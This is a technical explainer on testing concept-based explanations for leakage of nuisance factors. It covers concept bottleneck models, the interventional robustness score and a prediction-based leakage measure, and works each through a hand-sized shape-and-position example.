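# Testing concept-based explanations by intervening on nuisance factors

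## Concepts, nuisance factors and the do-operator

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms people already use. For example, an image classifier's output might be explained as "positive, because the object is square and large". More traditional methods highlight the pixels that most affected the output, but pixels are ambiguous. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a red sports car that a model tags as positive. A user cannot tell from a map of the important pixels whether the redness, the car or its sportiness made the difference. Named concepts remove this ambiguity, provided that the numbers the model labels with those names measure the named properties and nothing else.

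Often they measure something else too. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) showed this in *GlanceNets* using dSprites, a public collection of small images that each show one white shape on a black background. Five properties determine every image: the shape, its size, its rotation, and its horizontal and vertical position. They trained a network to turn an image into five numbers, three for the shape and one each for size and rotation. They supplied the correct shape, size and rotation for every training image, and in all of those images the shape sat almost exactly at the centre. Then they froze the network and fed it images with shapes near the bottom-left and top-right corners. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the five outputs to tell the two corners apart. If the outputs described only shape, size and rotation, the classifier should do no better than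 chance. Yet Marconato and colleagues report a leakage of 80% on the scale 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

Shape, position and the rest are *generative factors*, properties of the world that help cause the input. The factors that an explanation names form its *concept set*, which here is shape, size and rotation. Any generative factor outside that set is a *nuisance factor*, whether or not it matters for the task. Position is therefore a nuisance factor in this experiment, even though it was all that the corner classifier had to detect. A *feature* is a number or vector that the model computes and that the explanation labels with a concept's name. *Leakage* is information in a feature that does not belong to the concept it is named after. Formal definitions of leakage differ, but this loose one is enough for experiments like this.

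### Why accurate features can still leak

Developers usually judge a feature by its concept accuracy, meaning how often it gives the right value of the concept. Concept accuracy doesn't show whether the feature also contains other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training pushes a feature to contain everything about its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. In the worst case, a feature could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective for its concept.

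Most features are real numbers, so they can carry extra information. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the number falls. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.99 for "square" are equally correct, but the difference between them can depend on something other than squareness.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a network's concept outputs can carry information that the concept labels don't. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with every 4 and 5 removed, so the true answer to both was always no. After that network had finished training, a second network had to predict from its two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, whereas with the true concept labels it could only have guessed, at 50%. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute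 the gain to the way each concept output depends on the image's distance from the boundary that the network has learned for that concept, since this distance reflects general differences between images. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the single direction along which they vary most, and that component alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

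A skewed test set can hide the problem further. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) concede in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation may still reach high concept accuracy on such a set. For example, if nearly all the squares in the test images are on the right, a feature that measures position will appear to measure shape.

### Where the explanation comes from

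The paper by Koh and colleagues took up an older idea and gave it the form on which much later work builds. In a *concept bottleneck model*, an *encoder* g turns the input x into features, one for each concept, and a *label predictor* f turns the features into the final prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The input affects the prediction only through the features. In one application, the input is a knee x-ray, the ten concepts are clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of osteoarthritis. In the other, the model predicts a bird's species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The models did well by the usual measure, and on the bird task their features gave the right attribute about 97% of the time.

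Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, developers train the encoder first and then train the label predictor on the encoder's outputs. In joint training, they train both at once on a weighted sum of the concept errors and the label error. Joint training favours any information in the features that helps predict the label, regardless of which concept each feature is named after. However, this cannot explain the leakage in the digit experiment, which used sequential training, where the encoder never receives a signal from the label.

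In the simplest bottleneck models, a feature is a single number between 0 and 1. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a more general form that covers most current designs. In this form, a feature may be a vector, which a scoring function converts to the probability that the concept is present. The user sees this probability, while the label predictor receives the whole vector.

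*Post-hoc concept explainers* work on models that were not built around concepts. The best known is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). TCAV lets an analyst specify a concept after training by supplying a set of examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a model that scores how likely an image is to show a doctor, using TCAV to ask whether the concept "woman" affected the score. Explainers of this kind extract an activation for each concept from the model's internal state and then estimate its contribution to the output. Their explanations may be unfaithful, because the model need not have used the extracted concepts to reach its output. Bottleneck models avoid this problem, but in both families a concept's activation may not match the name it is given.

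The explanation itself usually takes the same form in either case, a list of pairs of weight and feature value. When the label predictor is linear, the score of a class is the sum Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ, where mⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ its weight for that class, and the explanation is

E = {(wⱼ, mⱼ) for every concept j}

If "square" has weight 2 and value 0.9, it contributes 1.8 to the score. In the GlanceNets paper, Marconato and colleagues note that once the list is given, the score no longer depends on the input, and in that sense the list is faithful to the model. This is true whatever the features measure, and giving "square" an unrelated name would not change the sum.

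### Observing a factor and setting it

Whether a feature responds to a nuisance factor is a causal question, and correlations in a dataset answer it badly. The standard tool for stating it is the *structural causal model*, which writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise:

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Paᵢ, Nᵢ)

Here Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents") and Nᵢ for the noise. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) use such a model for images and the features that a network computes from them. The generative factors cause the image, the image determines the features, and no generative factor causes another. The factors may still correlate, because they may share a common cause, called a *confounder*. In the paper's example, if a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in some colours, shape and colour correlate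 in the data on the printed objects although neither affects the other.

The *do-operation*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, sets a variable to a value from outside the model. do(G = g) replaces the equation that normally determines G with G = g and leaves every other equation unchanged. The joint distribution of a structural causal model is a product with one factor p(Xⱼ | Paⱼ) for each variable. An intervention drops the factor for the variable it sets and keeps the rest.

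Koh and colleagues offer a case from medicine that shows how this differs from ordinary conditioning. Suppose that arthritis of the knee and swelling are highly correlated, but that swelling does not cause arthritis. A doctor who sees a swollen knee should then raise her estimate of arthritis:

p(arthritis | swelling) > p(arthritis)

If someone could induce the swelling directly, the patient would be no more likely to have arthritis than before:

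p(arthritis | do(swelling)) = p(arthritis)

Conditioning on swelling selects the cases in which it arose naturally, along with whatever usually accompanies it. Intervening produces the swelling without those accompanying factors. Suter and colleagues prove that, in their model, setting one generative factor likewise leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, whereas conditioning on it in general does not. For example, painting a printed sphere red leaves it a sphere, even if most red objects from that printer are cubes.

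All of these operations act on the world or on a simulator of it. By contrast, overwriting a feature inside the model changes the model's state and leaves the object in the picture as it was.

### Information in bits

"The features contain information about position" can be made exact. The entropy of a variable A, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), measures the uncertainty about it in bits; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The *mutual information* between A and B is the amount by which knowledge of B reduces that uncertainty on average:

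I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. If a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss and is wrong one time in four, 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the report conveys only 0.19 bits despite being right 75% of the time. Mutual information is also symmetric and does not depend on the direction of causation. Swelling and arthritis, for example, share information in a population of patients whichever one causes the other.

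Almudévar and colleagues used this measure to find leakage without unusual images. This answers an obvious objection to the two experiments above, which both relied on such images (shapes in places where training never put them, digits to which neither concept ever applied). One of their datasets was MPI3D, which contains pictures of objects held up by a robot arm, and their concept set left out the arm's horizontal and vertical position. They trained one classifier to predict a left-out factor from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from the labels and the features together. The drop in entropy from the first to the second is the information that the features add about that factor.

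The bottleneck model predicted every concept with 100% accuracy. Its features still removed about 28% of the total uncertainty about the horizontal position, which the experimenters class as relevant to the task, and about 7% for the vertical position, which they class as irrelevant. For an ordinary network without concept training, the figures were 35% and 11%, so concept training reduced the nuisance information somewhat. These are estimates that depend on how well both classifiers learned, but a gap this large alongside perfect concept accuracy is hard to attribute to estimation error.

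### What is encoded, what is used, what the user reads

An encoder can put information about position into a feature without the prediction depending on it. The label predictor may give the feature a weight of zero, or combine two features so that their traces of position cancel. The dSprites experiment is evidence only about the encoder, because Marconato and colleagues trained no label predictor alongside it and used the classifier that found the corners only for measurement. In the digit experiment, the network that predicted odd and even was the model's own label predictor, so the result shows that the extra information affected the output.

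The explanation can also be wrong independently of both. A user who reads "shape, weight 2, value 0.9" will think of shape alone. If part of the 0.9 reflects position, the explanation misrepresents which properties of the picture mattered, even though its arithmetic is correct. When features are vectors, the user does not see the quantity that the label predictor received.

### The two-factor example

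A case with two binary factors is small enough to work out by hand. Let S be the shape in an image, 1 for a square and 0 for an ellipse, and let P be its position, 1 for right and 0 for left. The concept set contains only S, so P is a nuisance factor. S and P each equal 1 in half of the images, and they agree in 90% of the images because of a confounder. Suppose, for example, that the confounder is the illustrator, and that two illustrators each made half of the images. One draws only squares and puts 90% of them on the right, and the other draws only ellipses and puts 90% of them on the left.

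90% of the squares are on the right, so p(P = 1 | S = 1) = 0.9. If an editor makes both illustrators draw squares without changing where each tends to place shapes, half of the squares end up on the right, so p(P = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.5.

The encoder has no direct access to P. It picks up a trace of it, P′, such as faint shading that usually indicates the side. P′ is wrong in a random 20% of images, regardless of shape and position. Two features are both named "shape". The pure feature is M = S, and the leaky feature is M = S + 0.5P′.

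| S | P′ | Share of images | Pure feature | Leaky feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 1 | 1.5 |

The leaky feature takes a different value in each row, so its value determines both S and P′. Concept accuracy is the same for the pure and leaky features, because a threshold at 0.75 recovers the shape from either without error. The explanation always labels the entry "shape", but a square contributes the weight w under the pure feature and either w or 1.5w under the leaky one, depending on the shading.

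In the unaltered images, even the pure feature correlates with P, but only because of the illustrators' habits. Setting P by hand removes that correlation, but P still affects the leaky feature through the shading.

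## Do the features stay fixed when nuisance factors change?

A direct test for leakage is to hold the concept fixed, change the nuisance factors and measure how far the feature moves. Suter and colleagues quantify this with the *interventional robustness score* (IRS), which is 1 for a feature that never moves and lower for features that move more. We can work through the four steps of the calculation using the leaky feature from the two-factor example, M = S + 0.5P′.

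### From one movement to a score

Let C stand for the factors that stay fixed and V for the factors that vary. In the example, C is the shape S and V is the position P. The *post-interventional disagreement* (PIDA) is the distance between two averages of the feature:

PIDA(c, v) = d( E[M | do(C = c)], E[M | do(C = c, V = v)] )

E[…] is the expected value, the average over all the images that the intervention could produce. The distance d can be the absolute difference when the feature is a single number. The left-hand average is a baseline in which an editor sets the concept and lets the nuisance factors vary in their usual proportions. For the right-hand average, the editor also sets the nuisance factors.

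Half of all shapes are on the right, so the shading P′ equals 1 in half of the images, and the baseline average for squares is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the editor puts every square on the right, P′ equals 1 in 80% of the images and the average rises to 1.4. If it puts every square on the left, the average falls to 1.1. The PIDA is 0.15 in both cases. For ellipses, every average is lower by 1, so the PIDA is again 0.15.

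The next step takes the worst case over the nuisance values:

MPIDA(c) = maximum over v of PIDA(c, v)

This still depends on which concept value the editor chose, so Suter and colleagues average it over the concept values, weighting each by how often it occurs:

EMPIDA(C, V) = Σ p(c) · MPIDA(c), summed over the values c

For the leaky feature, all of these are 0.15.

EMPIDA is in the units of the feature. A movement of 0.15 is large for a feature that runs from 0 to 1 and negligible for one that runs into the thousands. The last step therefore divides by the same quantity computed with nothing held fixed and every factor, the concept included, at its most extreme setting:

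IRS = 1 − EMPIDA(C, V) / EMPIDA(∅, all factors)

The leaky feature has an overall average of 0.75. Squares on the right average 1.4 and ellipses on the left average 0.1, each 0.65 from the overall average, so its IRS is 1 − 0.15/0.65, or about 0.77. The pure feature M = S does not change with position, so its EMPIDA is 0 and its IRS is 1.

Suter and colleagues liken the score to R² in regression, the share of the variance that a model accounts for, except that IRS uses worst-case deviations. They describe a score of 0 as no robustness, but the formula allows negative scores. For example, a feature might equal S in nine of ten equally common positions and 1 − S in the tenth. Ellipses average 0.1 on this feature, and moving them all to the tenth position shifts their average by 0.9, to 1. Squares shift just as far. No value lies more than 0.5 from the overall average, so the score is 1 − 0.9/0.5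 = −0.8. This case is contrived, but it is a reason not to read 0.77 as "77% shape".

### The choices behind the definition

If the averages came from the images as the illustrators drew them, the score would depend on the illustrators' habits. Since 90% of the squares in those images are on the right, the leaky feature would average 1.37 over the squares instead of 1.25. Its average over squares on the left would still be 1.1, so the worst-case gap would grow to 0.27 and the score would drop to 0.58. If the illustrators stopped favouring one side, the score would go back up to 0.77 with the same encoder. Setting the shape with the do-operation removes this dependence on the correlation between shape and position, but the baseline still depends on how common each position is overall. If both illustrators put 90% of their shapes on the right, the baseline for squares would be 1.37 even under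 the do-operation.

Factors outside both C and V make conditioning less reliable. Suppose that large objects are usually red, and that a feature named "shape" responds to size but not to colour. Selecting red squares then selects mostly large ones, so the feature appears to respond to colour. Painting the squares red does not change their size, so the feature stays the same. Suter and colleagues can estimate the effects of such interventions from labelled observational data by reweighting the samples, assuming that no generative factor causes another.

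The worst case matters when a nuisance value is rare but has a large effect. Suppose a shape can appear in a hundred equally common positions, and a feature is correct in all but one, where it is too high by 1. The average PIDA over the positions is about 0.02, while the worst case is 0.99. Suter and colleagues are concerned with robustness here. For example, a robot that chooses its features for grasping objects needs them to stay reliable whatever colour the next object is.

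By contrast, the definition averages over concept values, weighting each by how often it occurs. A feature that leaks badly for one shape and not at all for the others will therefore get a good score if that shape is rare. If the shape makes up 1% of the images, even the largest leak there has a weight of only 0.01 in EMPIDA. Someone who cares about a rare concept value, such as an uncommon clinical finding, would have to look at its MPIDA separately.

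Suter and colleagues define the score for groups of features and groups of factors, partly because a model may need several features for one property. For example, it can describe an angle by its sine and cosine, and neither is enough alone. Setting several nuisance factors together also reveals effects that are invisible when only one is set. Suppose a feature rises by 0.5 whenever an object is either red and on the right or blue and on the left, with both colours and both sides equally common and independent. Setting only the side leaves the feature's average unchanged, because half of the objects are still red, and so does setting only the colour. Setting both moves the feature by 0.25 from that average.

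The choice of groups also determines which leakage the score can detect. If C contains shape, size and rotation, and V is position, then a "shape" feature that responds to size still scores 1, because the test holds size fixed. To detect leakage between concepts, the analyst has to hold only shape fixed and put size and rotation into V. V can also be a single factor that records where the data came from. Suter and colleagues suggest using the score this way to select the most accurate feature set for a prediction task among those that reach a given level of robustness.

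### Small movements and hidden information

Dividing the trace of position in the leaky feature by fifty gives M = S + 0.01P′. The worst-case movement falls to 0.003 and the normaliser to 0.503, so the IRS is about 0.99. The feature now takes the values 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, each of which still determines both the shape and the shading. A label predictor could recover P′ by subtracting the rounded value and multiplying the remainder by 100. IRS therefore measures the size of a movement, not the information it carries.

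Averaging can also hide a feature's movement completely. Suppose the feature equals S when P′ is 0, and is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low when P′ is 1. Its average is S wherever the object is, so the PIDA is always 0 and the IRS is 1, even though any value ending in .5 reveals the shading.

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues generalise the definition to deal with cases like this. They let d be any divergence between the two distributions of the feature, where Suter and colleagues compare only the means. One possible choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With the shape fixed, P′ equals 1 in 50% of the images at baseline and in 80% once every object is on the right. The distance is 0.3 for every feature that reveals P′, however small the trace:

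| Feature | EMPIDA (means) | Normaliser | IRS | EMPIDA (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| S + 0.5P′ | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.3 |
| S + 0.01P′ | 0.003 | 0.503 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| S, or S ± 0.5 when P′ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |

Which choice of d is better depends on the label predictor. If the features go into a linear predictor with moderate weights, a trace of 0.01 hardly changes the prediction, so the movement of the mean is the relevant quantity. A large network may amplify the trace, so the distance between distributions is safer.

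When the requirement is that nothing moves at all, the size of the trace stops mattering: S + 0.01P′ fails as surely as S + 0.5P′. The choice of d still matters, because the feature in the last row passes if d compares means and fails if it compares distributions. Marconato and colleagues use this requirement, with d as a divergence between distributions, to define *content-style separation*. They divide the generative factors into content, which is relevant to the task, and style, which is not, such that changing either does not affect the other. A model separates the two if its features also fall into two blocks and

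EMPIDA(content, content features) = 0

EMPIDA is an average of worst cases, so it can be zero only if every PIDA is zero for the concept values that occur. In that case, changing the style while the content stays fixed does not alter the distribution of the content features.

This property is asymmetrical, since it allows the style features to change with content. In dSprites, for instance, a feature for horizontal position could change with the shape, as long as the features for shape, size and rotation did not change with position. This one-way independence is what matters for an explanation that lists only the content features. The definition also allows the content features to mix with each other, so the "shape" feature may still respond to size.

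Their definition uses content, which depends on the task. The concept set depends instead on the concepts named in the explanation, so applying the definition to an explanation requires replacing content with the concept set.

### Scores for fifty learned features

Suter and colleagues tried IRS on dSprites with five kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Four of the five put extra pressure on the features to vary independently of one another. Each model learned ten features without labels, so the features had no names. For each feature, they computed IRS with one factor fixed and all the others varied, repeated this for every factor, and kept the highest score. They interpret the factor that gave the highest score as the one the feature mainly captures.

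They compared the result with two older scores for the same property, *disentanglement*, which means that each feature captures only one factor. The feature-importance score uses random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict the factors from the features, and it is high if each feature helps to predict only one factor. The mutual-information score is high if each feature shares information with only one factor. A further column, informativeness, shows how accurately the forests predict the factors.

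| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The scores rank the methods very differently. β-TCVAE comes first on IRS, ties for first on mutual information and comes last on feature importance, where DIP-VAE leads. Some of this disagreement has little to do with robustness, because β-TCVAE ended up with only a few active features and the scores differ in how they count inactive ones when averaging over the ten. IRS weights each feature by its normaliser, so a feature that barely responds to anything contributes little to the score. Suter and colleagues also used the settings from the original publications without tuning them, and they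 do not present the table as a ranking of the methods. Still, β-TCVAE's combination of the highest IRS and the lowest informativeness is notable, because a feature can become robust by responding to less.

Looking at features individually avoids the averaging problem. Across all fifty, mutual information and IRS tend to rise together, but some features score well on mutual information and badly on IRS. Suter and colleagues closely examine one of these, a DIP-VAE feature called Z6, which is in the top 18% by feature importance and the top 33% by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% by IRS. Its average value rises almost linearly with the size of the shape, which suggests the name "size", but changing the horizontal position, vertical position or rotation can still shift its value considerably when the size stays fixed. The older scores don't detect this because each of these relationships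 is noisy, and because part of the effect appears only when several factors change together. Another feature of the same model, Z3, follows the vertical position, stays nearly constant when the other factors change, and does well on all three scores.

Z6 gives good reasons to consider the worst case and to change several factors together, but it doesn't show that setting factors works better than conditioning on them. dSprites contains every combination of factor values exactly once, so its factors are independent and the two operations give the same averages. When one factor is fixed and all the others are set, each average also covers only one image, so the score depends on the most extreme image for each value of the fixed factor. Such a score is useful for finding vulnerabilities but is a poor guide to how often the feature goes wrong.

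Suter and colleagues recommend using IRS alongside the information-based scores. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) does this in its main comparison of models. It averages each model's rank over four metrics from different families, and IRS is the only interventional one.

### Agreement with other metrics when factors are dependent

Outside benchmarks, factors usually depend on one another. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that yellow bananas are common and yellow strawberries are not, so even a feature that perfectly captures shape carries information about colour. The pure feature carries information about position in the same way. A metric that penalises all information about other factors will therefore penalise good features.

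An earlier version of their paper shows how large the error can be. They drew three factors at random and defined four features by formula: the cosine of each factor, and pure noise. The feature-importance score was 0.99 while the factors were independent. When they replaced the third factor with the average of the other two, the score fell to 0.10, although each cosine feature still depended on only one factor. A metric from the FactorVAE paper had the opposite fault. When one of the features mixed two factors, the metric gave 0.80 with independent factors and a perfect 1 with dependent ones.

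The current version adds a comparison with IRS. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets, with different degrees of dependence between the factors, and measured how similarly IRS and each of the other metrics rank the encoders. Their own metric, *minimality*, is highest when a feature contains no information about the image beyond its own factor. Its rank correlation with IRS was consistently positive, even with dependent factors, and they report that earlier metrics lack this consistency. The correlation barely changed with the number of samples or with the number of bins they used for the feature values when estimating the information.

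This agreement supports using minimality as a stand-in for IRS, but it cannot validate IRS, because IRS was the standard against which minimality was judged. The agreement may also be partly due to the choice of bins. Twenty bins of equal width would put the values 0 and 0.01 of the feature S + 0.01P′ into the same bin, so an estimate of the feature's information would miss the small contribution from position. Minimality and IRS would then both rate the feature highly. In one of the paper's toy experiments, finer bins made minimality more sensitive to nuisance information in the features. With fine enough bins, minimality would penalise S + 0.01P′ heavily, while its IRS would stay at 0.99.

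## Leakage defined as what can be predicted after an intervention

The feature S + 0.01P′ barely changes when an editor moves an object, yet a suitable predictor can still recover the shading from it. A definition based on prediction counts this as leakage, however small the change. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues define leakage as the advantage a predictor gains from the features when guessing something they should contain no information about. They are worried about cases like a "red" feature that also activates on a few blue objects. If that activation leads the model to label a blue object positive, the explanation will be that the object was positive because it was red.

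### Two predictors and one label

The tester first chooses a label Y that depends only on nuisance factors. Y need not be the label the model was built to predict. For features named "shape" and "size", Y could be whether the object is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

The tester then intervenes on the nuisance factors. As before, let C stand for the concept factors and V for the nuisance factors. The tester draws values for V from a distribution q of their own choosing and leaves C alone, so the factors have the joint distribution

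p′(c, v) = p(c) · q(v)

The concept factors keep their usual frequencies and any correlations with one another, but they no longer correlate with V. In the two-factor example, the tester could toss a fair coin for each image and put the object on the right if the coin lands heads. Half of the squares and half of the ellipses are then on the right, whichever illustrator drew them. Without the coin toss, the illustrators' habits would let even the pure feature predict the position.

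Finally, the tester compares two predictors of Y. One uses the features M, and the other knows only how often each value of Y occurs. Each assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its score for an image is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Leakage, written Λ, is the gap between the best average scores that the two kinds of predictor can achieve:

Λ = max over h of E[log₂ h(Y | M)] − max over r of E[log₂ r(Y)]

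Here h is a predictor that uses the features and r is one that ignores them. With logarithms to base 2, Λ is in bits.

Let Y be the position P, set by the fair coin. The best predictor without features gives each side a probability of ½, for an average score of −1. The pure feature M = S is independent of the coin, so its Λ is 0 and the best accuracy is 50%. The leaky feature M = S + 0.5P′ reveals the shading, which indicates the correct side in 80% of images. The best predictor gives that side a probability of 0.8, for an average score of 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.722. The leaky feature therefore has a Λ of 0.278 bits and an accuracy of 80%. S + 0.01P′ has the same Λ and accuracy, because its value also determines the shading.

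### How the choice of interventions changes the score

Marconato and colleagues allow any distribution q under which Y varies. If the tester always puts the object on the right, there is nothing to predict and Λ is 0 for every feature.

Less extreme choices also change the score. If the tester puts 90% of the objects on the right, the leaky feature's Λ falls from 0.278 to 0.105 bits, although the encoder is the same. It falls partly because there is less uncertainty to remove, 0.469 bits instead of 1. The results still differ after dividing by this uncertainty, since the leaky feature removes 28% of it with an even split and 22% with a 90/10 split.

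Under the lopsided coin, the leaky feature does not improve accuracy. Even when the shading indicates the left, the object is on the right in 69% of cases, so the best guess is always "right" and the accuracy is 90% with or without the feature. The logarithmic score still reveals the leak, because it improves when the predictor is less confident in those cases.

To get a number that does not depend on q, a tester could take V itself as the label and report the largest Λ that any q produces. In information theory, this quantity is the capacity of the channel from the nuisance factors to the features. For the leaky feature, the fair coin already gives this maximum.

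A score of zero is less sensitive to q. If Y is V itself and Λ is 0 under one distribution that gives every nuisance value some probability, then Λ is 0 under every such distribution. However, a distribution that leaves out some values can miss a leak. For example, a feature might change only when the object is near the edge of the image, and a tester who never moves objects there would not detect the change.

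The tester cannot do the same with the concept factors, which keep their natural frequencies. Like EMPIDA, Λ therefore gives little weight to a leak that affects only a rare concept value.

### Upper and lower bounds

The average score of a predictor that ignores the features is −H(Y) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies of Y and the predictor's probabilities. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. The best such predictor therefore scores −H(Y). The same argument applies to each value of M separately, so the best predictor that uses the features scores −H(Y | M). If the encoder always gives the same features for the same image, then

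Λ = H(Y) − H(Y | M) = I(M; Y)

Some encoders add random noise, so that the same image gives different features each time. For these, the definition averages the predictor's probabilities over the encoder's draws before it takes the logarithm. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so Λ can be larger than the mutual information. The general result is

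I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(V; Y)

The upper bound holds because Y depends only on V. Once V is known, the image adds no information about Y, so no predictor that uses the image can do better than the best predictor that uses V. With Y = P and a fair coin, the upper bound is 1 bit.

Λ can be well above the lower bound. In the two-factor example, the noise is in the image, because the shading is sometimes misleading. Suppose instead that the image shows the position clearly and the encoder randomly gets P′ wrong in 20% of its draws. A single draw still carries 0.278 bits about the position. A predictor that always assigns a probability of 1 to the side indicated by P′ will, averaged over the draws, give the true side a probability of 0.8 for every image, so it favours the correct side every time. Its score is log₂ 0.8 = −0.322, and Λ is 0.678 bits. This higher figure is appropriate if the model averages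 over many draws when it is used, but it overstates what a user could learn from one set of feature values.

In practice, the measured leakage is usually too low, because the definition uses the best of all possible predictors and a tester trains only one kind. For example, the leaky feature takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the shading alternates from one value to the next. Logistic regression can use only one threshold, which falls at 0.75 with the fair coin. It then predicts the position correctly in 50% of images and recovers about 0.05 of the 0.278 bits. A predictor that treats the four values separately is correct in 80% of images.

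### An inequality that runs the other way

Marconato and colleagues also conclude from the lower bound that Λ can be zero only if the features contain no information about the nuisance factors. This doesn't follow. They appeal to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about anything else. From it they infer that I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; V). However, the label is a processed version of the nuisance factors, and its only connection to the features runs through them. The theorem therefore gives

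I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; V)

In the two-factor example, suppose Y is the position, except that a random 10% of the labels are wrong. The leaky feature then predicts Y with 74% accuracy and carries 0.173 bits about it, less than the 0.278 bits it carries about the position.

The mistake matters because a feature can leak one nuisance factor while the label depends on another. Suppose the label indicates whether the object is in the left or right half of a dSprites image, and a feature named "shape" also records the object's exact vertical position. If the tester sets the two coordinates independently, the feature doesn't help predict the label, and Λ is 0. But the feature still contains 5 bits of nuisance information if the 32 vertical positions in dSprites are equally likely.

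The step appears in the preprint that Marconato and colleagues posted in September 2023 and is unchanged in the journal version published that November. The proofs in the appendix do not use it, so the two bounds and the results derived from them still hold.

The tester can repair the argument by using the nuisance factors themselves as the label. Then I(M; Y) equals I(M; V), and a Λ of 0 does mean that the features are independent of the nuisance factors after the intervention. Testing every label that depends on V would establish the same thing. When V has finitely many values, one yes-or-no label for each combination is enough. For position in dSprites, that is 32 × 32 = 1,024 labels.

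Testing each nuisance factor separately can miss leakage about their combination. For example, a feature might reveal only whether an object is in one of two diagonally opposite quarters of the image. If all four quarters are equally common, the feature gives no information about left versus right alone or top versus bottom alone, but it gives one bit of information about the two together.

### What clean features guarantee

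Conversely, Marconato and colleagues prove that Λ is 0 if the features satisfy content-style separation, meaning that their distribution does not change when the nuisance factors change and the concepts stay fixed. The features then depend only on C and on noise. Because the intervention makes C independent of V, the features are independent of V and of any label that depends on V. This holds for every such label and every q, so a positive Λ for a single label proves that separation has failed.

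They treat the absence of information about V as equivalent to separation, but it is a weaker condition. Suppose a feature is 1 for squares and 0 for ellipses, always correct on the left but wrong in a random fifth of the images on the right. Squares and ellipses are equally common, so the feature equals 1 in half of the images on either side and does not help to predict the side. Even with position as the label, Λ is 0. But moving a square from left to right lowers the chance that the feature equals 1 from 100% to 80%, so the features are not separated. A predictor also given the true shape could detect the errors and infer that those images are on the right.

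This suggests a second repair, which is to give the true concept values to both predictors. Almudévar and colleagues did this in the MPI3D experiment, though with naturally occurring data. The best predictor's advantage is then I(M; V | C), and if every nuisance value has some probability, this is zero exactly when the features are separated. The repair changes nothing for the first four features in this table, because knowing the shape as well does not help a predictor to find the position from them:

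| Feature | IRS | Λ in bits | Λ in bits when both predictors know the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S + 0.5P′ | 0.77 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| S + 0.01P′ | 0.99 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| S, or S ± 0.5 when P′ = 1 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| S, but wrong in a fifth of images on the right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.108 |

A corollary covers leakage between the named concepts. Suppose the concept set includes shape and size, and the label depends only on size. Content-style separation allows the "shape" feature to respond to size, so that feature could still predict the label. Marconato and colleagues therefore assume a stricter property, alignment, under which each feature depends on a single concept and changes with it in a simple way. Then all the features other than those for size have a Λ of 0, even taken together. To test this, the tester treats size as a nuisance factor and sets it independently of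 shape, because a natural correlation between the two would let even a perfect "shape" feature predict size.

### The GlanceNets experiment

The dSprites experiment from the GlanceNets paper predates the definition by a year but follows its pattern. The label is the corner, q places objects only near the two corners, and the logistic regression, fitted on 80% of the corner images and tested on the rest, takes the place of the best possible predictor.

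Marconato and colleagues compared a concept bottleneck model with their own design, the GlanceNet. Like a bottleneck model, a GlanceNet has an encoder and a label predictor, but it also has a decoder that rebuilds the image from the features. It includes a rejection step, based on open-set recognition, that is meant to detect images unlike those in the training set. An image passes the first check if the decoder rebuilds it with a small enough error, and the second if its features are close enough to a prototype, a typical point the model has learned for one of the classes. Images must pass both checks to be accepted. The thresholds are set so that 95% of the training images pass each check, so at least 90% pass both.

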